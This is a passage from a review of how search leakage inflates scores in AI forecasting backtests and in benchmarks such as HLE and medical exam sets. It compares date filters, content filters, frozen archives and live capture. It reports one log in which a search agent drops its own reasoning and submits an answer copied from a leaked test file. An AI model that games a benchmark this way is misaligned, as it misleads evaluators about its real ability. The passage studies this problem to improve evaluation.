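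The amount of leakage also depends on which model is searching. When the team built the same system on GPT-OSS-120B, it achieved a Brier score of 0.1076 on a set of market questions, better than the 0.1195 for Claude Sonnet 4, the best of the other models. The team then found leaks in 17% of the news queries, affecting 57% of the questions, and dismissed the result as illusory. A leaky backtest can therefore rank the wrong model first by favoring the one that benefits most from the leaks.

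### Ranking leakage

The Electoral College article and the pages about the Wuhan laboratory are suspicious because they appeared so prominently in the results, even though they may contain nothing written after the chosen date. *Ranking leakage* occurs when a present-day search engine selects or orders old pages by what later turned out to matter. Paleka and colleagues point out that Google uses its current algorithms even when a user asks for pages from 2022.

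They also found that a search for "October 7" restricted to before 2022 returned prominent articles on conflict in the Middle East, although the date became widely known only after the Hamas attack of 2023. For comparison, they searched for "June 18" with the same restriction and got ordinary pages about the date that did not mention the Battle of Waterloo, fought on that day in 1815. A search for "Yamal" restricted to the first half of 2022 returned, in its top five results, a fan-forum discussion of Lamine Yamal, who is now a famous footballer but was then a 14-year-old in Barcelona's youth teams.

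Nobody can rerun Google's rankings from those years, so nobody can directly prove that the results would have looked different. Some of the results may have an innocent explanation. For instance, the Arab-Israeli war of 1973 was already under way on 7 October that year. Paleka and colleagues themselves present ranking leakage as a strong hypothesis.

Search rankings could still help a forecaster even when every page predates the cutoff. Suppose an agent in a backtest must predict, as of March, which of ten little-known politicians will lead their party by December. Every profile it finds is from before March and contains nothing about the result. But if the search engine ranks the eventual winner's profile first and omits several of the losers, an agent that treats prominence as a sign of importance will be more likely to pick the winner.

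The audit by El Lahib and colleagues could not detect this, because the judge graded each page on its own and would give all ten profiles a 0. Their forecasting test suggests that the effect may be small. Today's rankings had also selected the pages without later information, and the model did no better with those pages than with none. However, the model read more than 70 pages per question, which could have hidden any signal from their order, and the test used only one model.

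Paleka and colleagues suggest two remedies. A tester could rank pages with a simple formula based on how often the query's words occur in them, or with a language model old enough that its training data doesn't cover later events. They expect either remedy could make the search much worse.

### Deleting leaky pages afterwards

Because date filters leak, several teams also have a language model read each search result and remove it if it contains information from after the cutoff date, before the forecaster sees it. Murphy uses Google's Gemini 3 Flash for this and had another model, Grok 4.1 Fast, recheck 2,272 results returned with Brave's date filter on. Grok flagged 341 of them (15%) as leaks. Gemini had already removed 320 of these, leaving 21 leaks, about 1.5% of the results the forecaster saw.

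Gemini also removed 577 results that Grok considered clean. Murphy illustrates this kind of mistake with a general page about the climate of Dijon, which Gemini removed because it mentioned June 2025, when the cutoff was March 2025. Grok made mistakes too, and no human checked the verdicts, so all of these figures are approximate. The few remaining leaks were spread across 14 of the 76 questions for which the agent had searched the web.

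Deleting pages cannot undo ranking leakage, because it does not restore the pages that a search engine would have shown at the time. It can also bias the evidence that remains. Paleka and colleagues describe an article that originally pointed to the wrong outcome and that its publisher later corrected. Suppose a newspaper reported in May that a merger was about to collapse, then updated the story in June when the companies signed. A forecaster reading the original story in May might well have been misled. In the backtest, the filter deletes the page because of the June update, so the forecaster avoids the misleading evidence and scores better than it would have in May.

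Filtering can also bias scores downward. Chai and colleagues built a filter that is given the true answer and removes anything that states or strongly implies it. They acknowledge that this can remove a legitimate article from before the cutoff just because it pointed toward the right answer. The forecaster then loses some of the best evidence available at the time. The filter reduced the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100 compared with unrestricted web search. Because the comparison was not with date-restricted search, it does not show how much the filter changes scores beyond the effect of a date limit.

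Ma and colleagues tested a filter that has access to neither the question nor the answer. Four models answered the same 300 forecasting questions without search, with date-restricted results from the search service Tavily, and with those same results after the filter had removed suspect pages. Scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

| Model | No search | Date limit only | Date limit and content filter |
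|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5 | 45.5 | 72.5 | 56.1 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 41.5 | 73.2 | 58.1 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 42.2 | 73.4 | 60.8 |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 41.1 | 72.0 | 58.9 |

The filter removed between two fifths and three fifths of the apparent benefit of search. Ma and colleagues caution that this drop does not measure leakage alone. The filter kept only 40% to 43% of the results, and those it removed included announcements of scheduled events and speculation about the future, which a forecaster could legitimately have read. Few leaks got past the filter. In a separate check of 10,000 results that had passed it, another model flagged 137 as leaks, and human reviewers confirmed all of them. They found no leaks in a sample of 1,000 unflagged results.

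Changing only the filter moved scores by 13 to 16 points. In the main test by Ma and colleagues, where every model used the same filter, only 11 points separated the best of 27 model configurations from the worst. Backtest scores obtained with different filters are therefore not comparable, even on identical questions.

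## Evidence saved before the outcome compared with searches run after it

Researchers use date filters and content filters to try to reconstruct what a search would have returned on an earlier day. They can avoid this by collecting the forecasts before the outcome is known, or by saving the evidence then and running the forecasts later.

### Forecasts collected before the outcome

The benchmarks ForecastBench and FutureX collect forecasts on open questions. *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?* (2026) describes ForecastBench as comparing forecasts by AI systems, the public and experts. FutureX releases a new set of questions every week. Tao and colleagues counted 80 in the set for 16–22 September 2026.

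If the tester collects forecasts before the event, the answer date *A* is guaranteed to be later than both *C* and *R*, whatever the search engine returns and even if the training data runs past its stated cutoff. The tester doesn't need a date filter, so the agent can use the whole live web, as it would in ordinary use.

This protection ends at the submission deadline. *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) compares several agents on ForecastBench, whose live leaderboard limits submissions to three per email. The paper therefore reports its own runs of the other agents, scored on 229 questions that had resolved by 16 September. It excludes every forecast completed after the deadline, because by then an agent could have searched for the outcome.

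Saving evidence before the outcome means waiting for results. The same team entered three weekly rounds of FutureX in September 2026, and the organisers released the results about two weeks after each. Questions about more distant events take longer. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, describes the problem in *Iterating on a forecaster without waiting for the future* (2026). A developer who changes a prompt today and tests it in a live tournament has to wait a few months to learn, from a few hundred questions, whether the change helped. By then the news, the mix of questions and the competing systems have all changed, and nobody can rerun the last quarter with the old prompt.

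A live test is therefore a good way to rank systems that entered the same round, but it reveals little about why they ranked as they did. Tao and colleagues add that when each system does its own searching, the score mixes how well it searched with how well it reasoned about what it found.

Evaluators can avoid the wait for real outcomes by using a simulated world. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a turn-based strategy game. Forecasters get a fixed report on the state of a game and answer questions about later states. The software then continues the game and scores the answers. No web page can contain the result of a game that nobody has played yet. It is much less clear whether a system that forecasts Freeciv well also forecasts elections well.

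### Saved pages, ranked by live search

In *Bench to the Future*, Wildman, Bosse and colleagues (2025) save web pages and let agents use them to forecast questions that have already resolved. Their first edition has hundreds of questions, each with tens of thousands of pages. FutureSearch, where they work, says it crawls the pages for its current edition before each question resolves, so the agent does not see later edits.

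Search is harder to freeze than the pages it returns. El Lahib and colleagues explain that the original system sends each query to live Google and then drops every result that is not in the saved collection. The ranking of the remaining results could therefore reflect information from after the pages were saved, a possible bias that Wildman and colleagues acknowledge. FutureSearch says the third edition's search engine runs over a frozen copy of the web but does not explain how it ranks the pages.

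The benchmark has grown quickly. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) describes a second edition with 1,417 questions and 15 million saved documents. FutureSearch's article gives 1,907 questions for the third edition, and a later FutureSearch leaderboard (2026) gives 2,386.

The number of questions matters because good forecasters' scores differ by very little. On the third edition, FutureSearch's own system beat the best single-model agent in its comparison, Claude Opus 4.8 at maximum effort, by 0.010 on a scale that combines Brier scores with a similar measure for numeric questions. Both answered about 1,800 questions, and the margin of error on that lead was still roughly 0.003 either way. Halving that margin would take four times as many questions. A full run costs around $2,000 and finishes within hours, so a developer can test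 one change at a time on identical questions and pages.

Wildman and colleagues report that forecasts made from saved evidence give results comparable to forecasts made with the open internet on questions that were unresolved at the time, and FutureSearch says that the two methods rank systems similarly. Both claims come from FutureSearch, which built the benchmark and whose own system leads it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, also publishes the scores, but it takes them from FutureSearch's page.

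FutureSearch reports that the same agent ranked first among 163 bots in a Metaculus tournament on open questions. This is some outside evidence that its lead did not come mainly from hindsight in the search rankings, since such a lead would be unlikely to carry over to open questions. However, hindsight that helped every agent equally would improve all the scores without changing the order, so agreement between the agents' rankings is little evidence of whether the scores are too good.

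Saved questions still go out of date as training cutoffs move later. According to FutureSearch, those in the second edition cover October to December 2025, months before GPT-6 Astra's stated cutoff. This kind of test is safe from contamination only until a model's training reaches the events, although FutureSearch writes that it cannot be contaminated because the future appears in no training data. Wildman and colleagues plan for questions going out of date by continually adding new ones.

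A saved collection also limits what an agent can find. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) objects that an agent cannot find evidence the benchmark's creators did not collect, however relevant it is. An agent with an unusual but excellent idea about where to look gets no credit if nobody saved the page. Saving tens of thousands of pages per question makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out.

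### A Reddit archive with a cutoff for each market

In *HINDCAST*, Ye, Dineen and colleagues (2026) replace live search with an archive of 220,943 posts and about 18 million comments from 20 Reddit communities, written between January 2024 and January 2026. Every document has an exact creation time. They pick a date for each question, and the database returns only documents created before it. The check runs inside the database on every request, so the agent cannot get around it by rewording a query.

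The archive's search ranks posts by how close they are in meaning to the query, as measured by a small language model from 2025. This avoids Google's rankings, which reflect later information about what mattered. A little hindsight may remain, because Ye and colleagues dropped posts with a voting score below 5. Readers can vote after the cutoff, so posts that turned out to be right may have been more likely to be kept.

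The questions come from Polymarket, a site where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens. A contract's price is a rough probability of the event, so testers can compare the model's forecast with a human one from the same date. Ye and colleagues tested nine open-weight models on 216 markets, once with no search and once with the archive. Searching the archive improved the Brier scores of eight models. The largest Qwen3 model they tested went from 0.234 to 0.179, while a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 got worse, from 0.256 to 0.318.

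The benefit depended on the topic. It was largest for sports, awards and commodity prices, which Reddit users discuss in factual detail. Search hurt forecasts most on entertainment markets, nearly all of which asked whether a given song would top the Billboard chart. Most songs don't, and a model without search usually predicted no. With search, it found fans predicting a hit and treated their enthusiasm as evidence. This harm is hard to see in a backtest whose filter lets later pages through, because a page with the final chart would give the model the correct answer.

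Ye and colleagues' choice of markets probably makes search look more helpful than it usually is. They started with 3,427 markets that had a yes-or-no result and used a language model to check how strongly the archive supported the side that won. They kept only the markets with strong evidence, then balanced the yes and no answers. Markets that haven't been screened using the outcome are more likely to have thin or misleading evidence, so the average gain from search across all markets could be smaller.

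The cutoff date also creates a small risk of revealing the answer. Ye and colleagues set it to the day before the market closed, or to 31 January 2026 if that was earlier. A market can stay open after the answer is known, and then even a perfectly enforced cutoff would not exclude the answer. The median gap between cutoff and closing was 23 days, so this probably affected few markets.

### A replayed news stream

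*HINDCAST* fixes its archive at one date per question, whereas *FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) moves the date forward. An agent starts on 24 December 2025 with 330 open questions and about 7.12 million news articles. It can search, make or revise forecasts, and then move to the next day, when new articles arrive and some questions resolve. By the end of March 2026, another 244,000 articles have been added. The agent sees the results of resolved questions and can learn from its mistakes, which neither of the other two designs tests.

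The articles come from Common Crawl News, whose saved copies do not change when publishers edit the originals. Goel and colleagues search it with their own program. They had considered external search services such as Brave but found problems with the date filtering. They also turned off web search and download commands, and the agent has no permission to read folders dated after the simulation's current day.

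Because the questions have no answer options, an agent must name up to five possible answers and give each a probability. The score is

1 − Σ (*p* − *y*)²

where the sum runs over the answers the agent named and the correct one, *p* is the agent's probability, and *y* is 1 for the correct answer and 0 for the others. Higher is better here, unlike for the ordinary Brier score. An agent that gives 60% to the right answer and 20% to a wrong one scores 1 − (0.16 + 0.04) = 0.80. An agent that names nothing scores 0, and one that puts everything on a wrong answer scores −1.

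The best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.5, ranked the correct answer first on 25% of the questions. Several others scored below 0 and would have done better by not answering. The low accuracy is fairly good evidence that the restriction on looking up answers worked, since an agent that could look up most of the answers would have got most of the questions right.

In further runs with GPT-5.5, accuracy fell from 24.8% to 17.9% when Goel and colleagues stopped new articles from arriving after the first day. It rose to 31.2% when they instead asked each question separately, one day before it resolved. A benchmark that freezes its evidence too early will make an agent look worse than it would be in use. The saved news also omits social media posts, and Goel and colleagues think this is why the agent's forecasts on one election lagged behind the market's.

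The questions are also open to the logical leakage described earlier, because Goel and colleagues generated them from Al Jazeera articles about the events. One of the agents, DeepSeek V4 Pro, often lost points by predicting outcomes such as "no new appointment". Such forecasts are sensible in ordinary life, but an agent that guessed how the questions were made could avoid them in this test, even with no access to later articles.

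### Saving the search results themselves

The three designs above save documents and build a separate way to search them. In *FORECASTGYM*, Tao and colleagues instead use *live capture*, which saves what commercial search services return while the question is open. This also preserves the selection and order of the results.

A screening of 6,754 markets on the prediction sites Polymarket and Kalshi in September 2026 excluded those priced below 10% or above 90%, those closing within 48 hours, and those with vague rules. That left 279 markets. Of the 150 selected from these, 109 concerned sports or culture.

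Every two days, a language model wrote up to four queries per question. One was for the rule or source that would settle the question, one for the latest news, one for how often similar events happen, and one for reasons the likely outcome might not happen. A program sent the queries to four services. Serper returns Google's results, Exa searches its own index by meaning, and Tavily and Parallel return page text or excerpts chosen for the query. If a service's results left a gap, the model could send it two more queries. The program marked a late collection as missing instead of filling it in afterwards.

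Fourteen days of collection produced 614 *evidence states*, each holding the saved search results for one question at one time. The states contain about 131,000 results in total, and the searches cost about $130. A forecaster can later go through a question's states in order without live search. Before the forecaster sees the results, the replay program hides items dated later than the state and items that give the market's own price, which a model could copy.

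Tao and colleagues write the difference between live capture and a date filter as two formulas. Let *t* be the date of the forecast and *T* a later date, after the outcome. Let *W* be the web at a given time, and *S*(*Q*, *W*) the results of running queries *Q* on it. A date filter gives

results dated before *t* = {*d* in *S*(*Q*, *W* at *T*) : date(*d*) ≤ *t*}

and live capture gives

results retrieved at *t* = *S*(*Q*, *W* at *t*)

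Evidence saved at time *t* was all on the web by then, whatever date it carries. A later search limited to pages dated no later than *t* can include text written after *t*, because a rewritten page may keep its old date. It can also miss pages that were available at *t* but have no date. For example, if a football club posts an undated injury list on Friday, a forecaster searching that day would find it, but a later search with a strict date filter would exclude it.

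Both errors have many chances to occur. Only 36.8% of the documents that Tao and colleagues saved had a publication date, and 6.7% of those were dated after the day the program retrieved them. Most of these were previews or score pages that carried the date of the coming match, and the sites would later replace their contents with the result. The replay program hides such pages as a precaution, so even live capture loses some evidence that a forecaster could have read.

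### Repeating the searches after settlement

Tao and colleagues tested date filters by comparing filtered searches with the saved results. For each of 60 settled questions, 44 of them on sports or culture, they took the last state saved before the event. They then reran two of the original queries, one for the latest news and one for contrary evidence, with each service's date filter set to the time of that state.

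A language model that was given the outcome marked each result that contained later information and judged whether the marked results for a question nearly stated the answer. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash then forecast answers to the questions using the different sets of results.

| Search results | Results marked as leaking | Questions with the outcome revealed | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tavily, saved while the question was open | 3% | 10% | 0.224 |
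| Tavily, date filter | 18% | 60% | 0.137 |
| Exa, date filter | 27% | 92% | 0.080 |
| Serper, date filter | 17% | 43% | 0.194 |

Without a filter, the services revealed the outcome for between 73% and 90% of the questions. The filters on Tavily and Serper lowered that share, but not nearly enough. Exa's filter did not lower it. Exa revealed 90% of outcomes without the filter and 92% with it, a difference of one question. Parallel has no filtered result because its filter can only keep pages published after a chosen date.

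The services failed in different ways. Exa removed every result it had dated after the cutoff, but it had no date for 61% of the results and let those through. Of the results Serper returned, 12% were dated after the cutoff. Tavily gives no dates, so a tester cannot check what its filter did. The leaking results were mostly final scores, company earnings and software changelogs.

Tao and colleagues give two reasons why the figure for the saved results is 10% rather than zero, even though those results were saved before the outcome. Some outcomes were effectively public already. For example, if a market asks whether a game's average review score will stay above a threshold, the score may already be above it while the market is open, and a forecaster is entitled to use that. In other cases the judge raised a false alarm, for example by mistaking an article about an earlier match for a report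 of the one in question.

The 10% (6 of the 60 questions) is roughly the rate this judge gives when no later page can have got in, so it is a better baseline than zero for the other rows. Subtracting it leaves about 50 points for Tavily, 82 for Exa and 33 for Serper. These figures are approximate because the judge may make mistakes at a different rate on each service's results.

For two of the services, forecasts were much better with the filtered results than with the saved ones. The Brier score improved by 0.087 for Tavily and 0.144 for Exa. By comparison, FutureSearch's lead over the best single-model agent on its frozen pages was 0.010. A developer who compared one system on saved evidence with another on filtered search could easily mistake the benefit of leaked information for better forecasting.

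Market prices at the last saved state scored 0.176 across all 144 settled questions. Gemini easily beat that score with filtered results from Tavily or Exa, but no model in the study did so with saved results. If a model beats the market by a wide margin in a backtest on such questions, that is reason for suspicion.

Serper's improvement, from 0.224 to 0.194, was not statistically significant, and with 60 questions a difference of 0.030 could be due to chance. The difference also does not isolate the effect of Serper's leak, because the score of 0.224 comes from Tavily's saved results. Elsewhere in the study, Gemini forecast worse from Serper's saved results than from Tavily's, so the leak may have improved Serper's score by more than 0.030. The result does not show that Serper's filter is safe, since Serper's results contained the outcome for 26 of the 60 questions.

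The model did not make full use of what it found. Exa's results revealed 92% of the outcomes, and a model that relied on them completely would have scored well below 0.080. The study's standard prompt instructed models not to use any knowledge of events after the forecast date, which may have limited the gain but did not prevent it.

### Two figures for Google

Serper passes on Google's results, but it is largely a coincidence that its 43% is close to the 41% of questions for which El Lahib and colleagues found a direct answer through Google's own date filter.

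| | El Lahib and colleagues | Tao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 393 from Metaculus | 60 from Polymarket and Kalshi |
| Date limit | Day the question opened | Last saved state before the event |
| Queries per question | 10 to 20 | 2 |
| Material judged per question | About 100 web pages | 12 to 16 search results |
| What counted | A page that directly gives the answer | Results that together all but state the answer |
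| Share of questions | 41% | 43% |

Some of these differences affect the figures in opposite directions. El Lahib and colleagues looked at far more material, which gives a leak more chances to appear. They also fetched the pages, while Tao and colleagues judged only the text that the search service returned, which for Google is often a line or two. But Tao and colleagues used a looser standard that counted strong hints as leaks. Counting those hints would have raised El Lahib and colleagues' figure to 71%.

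The questions differ too. The result of a football match appears on many pages within minutes, and a search for the latest news about the match will probably find one of those pages. Many Metaculus questions are about slower political or scientific developments, which fewer pages report in a single sentence. Publishers had also had years to update their pages about the older questions in that audit, whereas Tao and colleagues searched within about two months of the events.

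With only 60 questions, the 43% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, so whether the two results match precisely is unimportant. Both support the conclusion that a date limit on Google lets the answer through for a large share of questions. A tester cannot use them to predict the share for a new set, and neither figure is suitable as a correction factor.

Prophet Arena, another live forecasting benchmark, has also used search results saved in advance to audit searches limited to a past date. Tao and colleagues describe that audit briefly. The benchmark's makers acknowledge that today's search rankings can still leak later information and that their method of detecting leaks makes mistakes. The data they release omits the text of the pages, so other researchers cannot reproduce exactly what a forecaster saw.

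### What saved results leave out

A forecaster in *FORECASTGYM* reads the results of queries it did not write. It cannot follow a clue to a new search or open a page to read the rest, so it misses useful information. Tao and colleagues examined the states in which the models' forecasts were much worse than the market's. In their analysis, a language model attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to public information that the models had not been shown as to information they had misread. Often another service had returned the missing fact, or none of the queries had covered it.

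Some evidence never appears as text that a search service indexes, so saving more search results would not capture it. For one album, every service returned forecasts of at most 46,000 sales in the first week, while traders in the market put the chance of more than 50,000 at 99%. The album sold 61,000. The traders may have been watching streaming counts or sales trackers.

Live capture also has to start before anyone needs it. A team that wants to test a forecaster on the events of 2024 cannot save those searches now, so it must use an archive built at the time or accept the risk of a date filter. The first batch covers only two weeks of mostly sports and culture markets, so researchers can learn little from it about how fast evidence changes, or how badly filters leak, on questions that stay open for a year.

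To keep the questions fresh, Tao and colleagues rank a model on a batch only if its developer released it before the batch opened. As a check, they also tested OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which came out after the questions had been resolved, but they did not rank it. Without any evidence it scored 0.266, slightly worse than a constant forecast of 50%, so its forecasts showed no sign of information about the outcomes. Its reported training cutoff is April 2026, well before the batch opened.

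## Experiments on published question sets: contaminated subsets and blocked sources

A model with web search can look up the answer to a forecasting question once the event has happened, and to an exam question once the answer key is online. Test makers often publish the key the day they release the test so that others can score their own models. NIST, the US standards agency, points out that agents can find solutions on the sites that host a benchmark even when the benchmark is newer than the model.

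Some researchers estimate how much lookup raises a score by comparing the agent's score on questions whose answers it came across during the run with its score on the rest. Others block the websites where the answers appeared and ask the affected questions again. The two methods can give very different results.

### Copies of the tests on Hugging Face

Han and colleagues at the AI data company Scale AI published their study in August 2025, and Wang and colleagues credit it as the first formal discussion of search-time contamination. Han's team tested three search agents from the company Perplexity on three question sets. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) has 2,500 expert-written questions from over a hundred fields, SimpleQA has 4,326 short factual questions, and GPQA has 448 science questions, which the agents answered four times each.

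HLE and GPQA both had safeguards against this kind of leak. Both tests are gated on Hugging Face, so users must meet certain conditions before they can see the files. But several people with access had uploaded copies without the gate. The official files also contain a canary string, a unique marker that helps AI developers find the test and remove it from their training data, but some of the uploaders had deleted this marker.

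A short program checked the web address of every source an agent retrieved. If the address contained "huggingface" and the name of the test, the question counted as contaminated. The table gives the share of questions that were contaminated.

| Agent | HLE | SimpleQA | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Pro | 3.36% | 1.20% | 2.34% |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | 3.44% | 1.11% | 1.90% |
| Sonar Deep Research | 3.36% | 0.99% | 4.15% |

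The check is crude because, for HLE, the program looked only for the lowercase letters "hle", so it would miss a copy labeled "HLE" and wrongly count a dataset labeled "athletes". It ignored every website other than Hugging Face. It also did not establish that the agent had seen the row with its own question, though some of the logs leave little doubt that it had. In one, Sonar Deep Research worked out an answer to an HLE question, found a different answer in an uploaded copy, and submitted the answer from the copy.

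Han and colleagues also tested agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which almost never retrieved a Hugging Face link. The researchers suspect that those companies' search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The rarity of these links is weak evidence that the agents did not retrieve the answers, since they could have found them elsewhere, as Google's agent later did on MedQA.

On HLE, Sonar Pro's accuracy was over 10 points higher on contaminated questions than on the others, and Sonar Deep Research's was about 20 points higher. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro got every contaminated question right, around 7 points better than on the rest. That difference was not statistically significant, because each model had only about 50 contaminated questions and high accuracy on the others. Sonar Deep Research's accuracy on SimpleQA was only 1.3 points higher on contaminated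 questions.

### Blocking Hugging Face

A gap like the one on HLE could arise because the agents copied answers or because the contaminated questions were easier. To find out which, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the contaminated questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, so the agents had been benefiting from the copies.

The 15% applies only to the contaminated questions. If it means percentage points, which the paper does not specify, the effect on all of HLE is about half a point, or a dozen questions out of 2,500. The abstract of Han and colleagues' later workshop version omits the figure and mentions only "a drop in accuracy". Half a point can still matter when the leading models' scores are close. At the time of the study, OpenAI's o3 led its o4-mini by only 2.2 points on HLE.

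The best argument for blocking is the GPQA result described earlier, where blocking revealed a benefit to Sonar Deep Research that splitting had hidden. The size of this effect is uncertain. The agent answered every question four times, so its 74 contaminated GPQA runs could come from as few as 19 questions.

### Five search conditions

Han and colleagues ran the tests under five search conditions to look for places other than Hugging Face where an agent could find answers.

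| Condition | What the agents could retrieve | Result on HLE and SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|
| Default | Anything | Highest accuracy |
| No search | Nothing | Far below default |
| Hugging Face blocked | Anything on other sites | Slightly below default |
| Only Hugging Face | Hugging Face pages | Well below the date cutoff |
| Date cutoff | Pages dated before the test's release | Below default, well above no search |

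GPQA scores barely changed under any condition, which suggests that the agents could answer most of its questions without looking anything up. On HLE, search roughly tripled Sonar Deep Research's score. Very little of that gain came from Hugging Face, as expected, since only 3% of the questions were affected.

Han and colleagues conclude that much of the useful evidence is in other sources, such as papers, blogs and mirrors of the tests, and that some of it may be contamination too. It could also be ordinary reference material, which a search tool is meant to find. Blocking one site cannot show which it is.

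The researchers used Perplexity's date filter to limit the search to pages from at least one day before each test came out. Nobody could have copied those pages from the published test, so if accuracy drops under the cutoff, pages from after the release must have been raising it. Accuracy did drop on HLE and SimpleQA, most visibly for Sonar Deep Research on HLE.

How much this proves depends on the filter, which Perplexity says relies on the date information attached to each page in its index. Pages without that information can get through, and the results may be incomplete for material from either side of the cutoff. The audits of other search services also found later text getting past their filters. The drop understates the contamination if copies of the test got through, and overstates it if the filter also removed harmless older pages.

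Even a perfect date filter would remove some legitimate evidence, such as a review article that appeared after HLE and explains the chemistry behind one of its questions. Pages from before the release can also give away answers, since some question writers may have adapted material that was already online. The drop in score therefore combines the loss of leaked answers with the loss of legitimate evidence, and it does not show how large either loss is.

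### Six medical question sets

In June 2026, Wang and colleagues studied sources beyond Hugging Face, using medical exam questions because revision sites, flashcard collections and forums copy them so widely. Most of their results come from Tongyi Deep Research, an agent made by the Chinese company Alibaba, where some of the researchers work. Its logs show every query it sends and every page it opens, details that are generally hidden in commercial agents.

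To detect the mildest of the three grades of leak described earlier, in which the search results contain only a suspicious web address, they compared addresses with a list of patterns. The list includes all of GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and any address containing a word such as "quiz", "question" or "test", so many of the addresses it flags are probably harmless.

For pages with the question but no answer, they measured the longest stretch of text the page shared with the question, as a fraction of the question's length. For pages with the answer, they gave the language model DeepSeek V4 Pro the question, the correct answer and the page. The model could report a leak only if the page had a long verbatim passage from the question paired with the correct answer. A near-copy that changed the patient's age or lab results did not count.

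Human annotators then checked the answer detector on two of the sets. On MedQA, about 95% of the leaks it reported were real. On the first 160 questions of Medbullets, all the leaks it reported were real, and it found 83% of those the annotators found. But the detector reported only ten leaking steps in all of Medbullets, so the 83% is based on a handful of cases. The strict rule excludes pages that paraphrase a question, so the true leak rates are more likely to be higher than lower.

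The table groups together all questions for which the agent found an explicit answer, whether or not it also found a page that had the question without the answer.

| Question set | Year | Questions | Answer found | Accuracy when found | Accuracy on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 2020 | 1,273 | 34 (2.7%) | 97% | 91% |
| MMLU (medical) | 2021 | 544 | 42 (7.7%) | 98% | 95% |
| MedMCQA | 2022 | 2,089 | 507 (24.3%) | 95% | 87% |
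| MedXpertQA | 2025 | 2,450 | 23 (0.9%) | 74% | 41% |
| Medbullets | 2025 | 298 | 9 (3.0%) | 89% | 76% |
| HLE-149 | 2025 | 149 | 3 (2.0%) | 100% | 25% |

MedMCQA, which comes from Indian postgraduate entrance exams, is by far the worst affected, with answers found for nearly a quarter of its questions. HLE-149 is a set of 149 biology and chemistry questions from HLE that other researchers had checked for errors.

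Wang and colleagues write that the agent's accuracy exceeds 95% once it has found an answer, however difficult the medical task. This is roughly true of the three older sets, but on MedXpertQA the agent got only 17 right of the 23 questions whose answers it had found. The three newer sets have only 35 leaked answers in total, and the 100% accuracy on HLE-149 is based on three questions.

### The same questions with different agents

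These rates depend on the agent as well as the questions, so a tester cannot apply the rate measured for one agent to another. Wang and colleagues gave the first 100 MedQA questions to three commercial agents and examined the pages the agents visited. Gemini Deep Research opened a page containing the question and answer for 60 of the questions, Step Deep Research for 9, and Valyu Deep Research for none. Tongyi Deep Research found answers to 2.7% of the full set, though the researchers used a different method to detect those leaks.

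Wang and colleagues suggest that Step's search engine is geared more towards Chinese pages, and that Valyu avoids the exam sites because it draws on curated sources such as PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. They tested the explanation for Valyu by giving it 100 questions from PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed abstracts. This time it leaked on 65 or 78 of the questions (the paper gives both figures).

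Whether that should count as contamination is debatable. PubMedQA usually gives the model the abstract and asks it to answer from that, so an agent that finds the abstract on its own has recovered what the test normally supplies. It has an unfair advantage only if the tester wanted to know what the agent could work out without the paper.

### How much the medical scores rose

The study's most quoted result is probably that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. This figure is for HLE-149 and appears to be the difference between the agent's accuracy on the whole set (24.8%) and its accuracy on questions for which no suspicious address turned up (20.8%).

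Leaked answers cannot explain all of that gap. The agent found answers to three of the 149 questions, which added at most 2 points to its score. The rest of the gap comes from 66 questions for which the agent saw a suspicious address but found neither the question nor the answer. It got 18 of those right (27%), compared with 16 of the 77 questions without a suspicious address (21%). A difference that small, on so few questions, could easily be due to chance.

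The inflation on MedMCQA could be larger, because the agent found 507 answers there. Inflation is the share of affected questions multiplied by the gain on them. That gain depends on how the agent would have done on those questions without the leaks, which Wang and colleagues did not measure, so the inflation varies widely with the comparison chosen.

| Assumed accuracy without the leak | Source of the assumption | Inflation of the MedMCQA score |
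|---|---|---|
| 90% | Questions with no suspicious address | 1.1 points |
| 84% | Questions with a suspicious address and nothing more | 2.5 points |
| 72% | All questions with search switched off | 5.4 points |

Search raised the agent's overall MedMCQA score by 15 points. Leaked answers account for a thirteenth to more than a third of that gain, depending on the assumption. If the leaked questions were harder than average, the effect could be even larger.

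Some of Wang and colleagues' own results give reason to doubt their assumption that questions with and without leaks are about equally difficult. They used survival analysis, a technique doctors use to study how long patients live after a treatment. Here, each step of the agent's search is a unit of time, and the event being timed is the agent's first correct answer. The analysis estimates how much more or less likely a first correct answer becomes at each step once the agent has encountered a leak.

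After an explicit answer turned up, the agent was between 2.2 and 8.9 times as likely to answer correctly, depending on the set. The 8.9 figure is for HLE-149, which had three leaked questions, and its margin of error runs from about 2.5 to 32. After a suspicious web address alone, the agent was less likely to answer correctly on five of the six sets. This is probably because such addresses tend to appear when the agent is stuck and has searched for a while, which happens more often on questions it finds hard.

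The before-and-after comparison of the agent's provisional answers, described earlier, largely avoids this problem and is good evidence that the agent uses the answers it finds. It doesn't measure the effect on the final score, because the agent might have worked out many of those answers itself a few steps later.

### Splitting and blocking compared on the same runs

A newer experiment, *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026), allows a direct comparison of the two methods. It tested five open agents on what appears to be BrowseComp, an OpenAI test of facts that are hard to find on the web. A run was flagged as leaked if the agent's queries or page requests matched a pattern, such as the benchmark's name, and a language model confirmed that the returned text closely matched the question. *Glasseek* then measured accuracy with known leak sources blocked, including Hugging Face datasets,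 GitHub repositories and answer files on the test machine.

The table gives each method's estimate of how much the leaks raised accuracy. Accuracy on questions without leaks is calculated from the overall scores and leak rates that Pang and colleagues report. "Gain by splitting" is the difference in accuracy between leaked questions and the others, and "gain by blocking" is the difference in accuracy on the leaked questions before and after the block.

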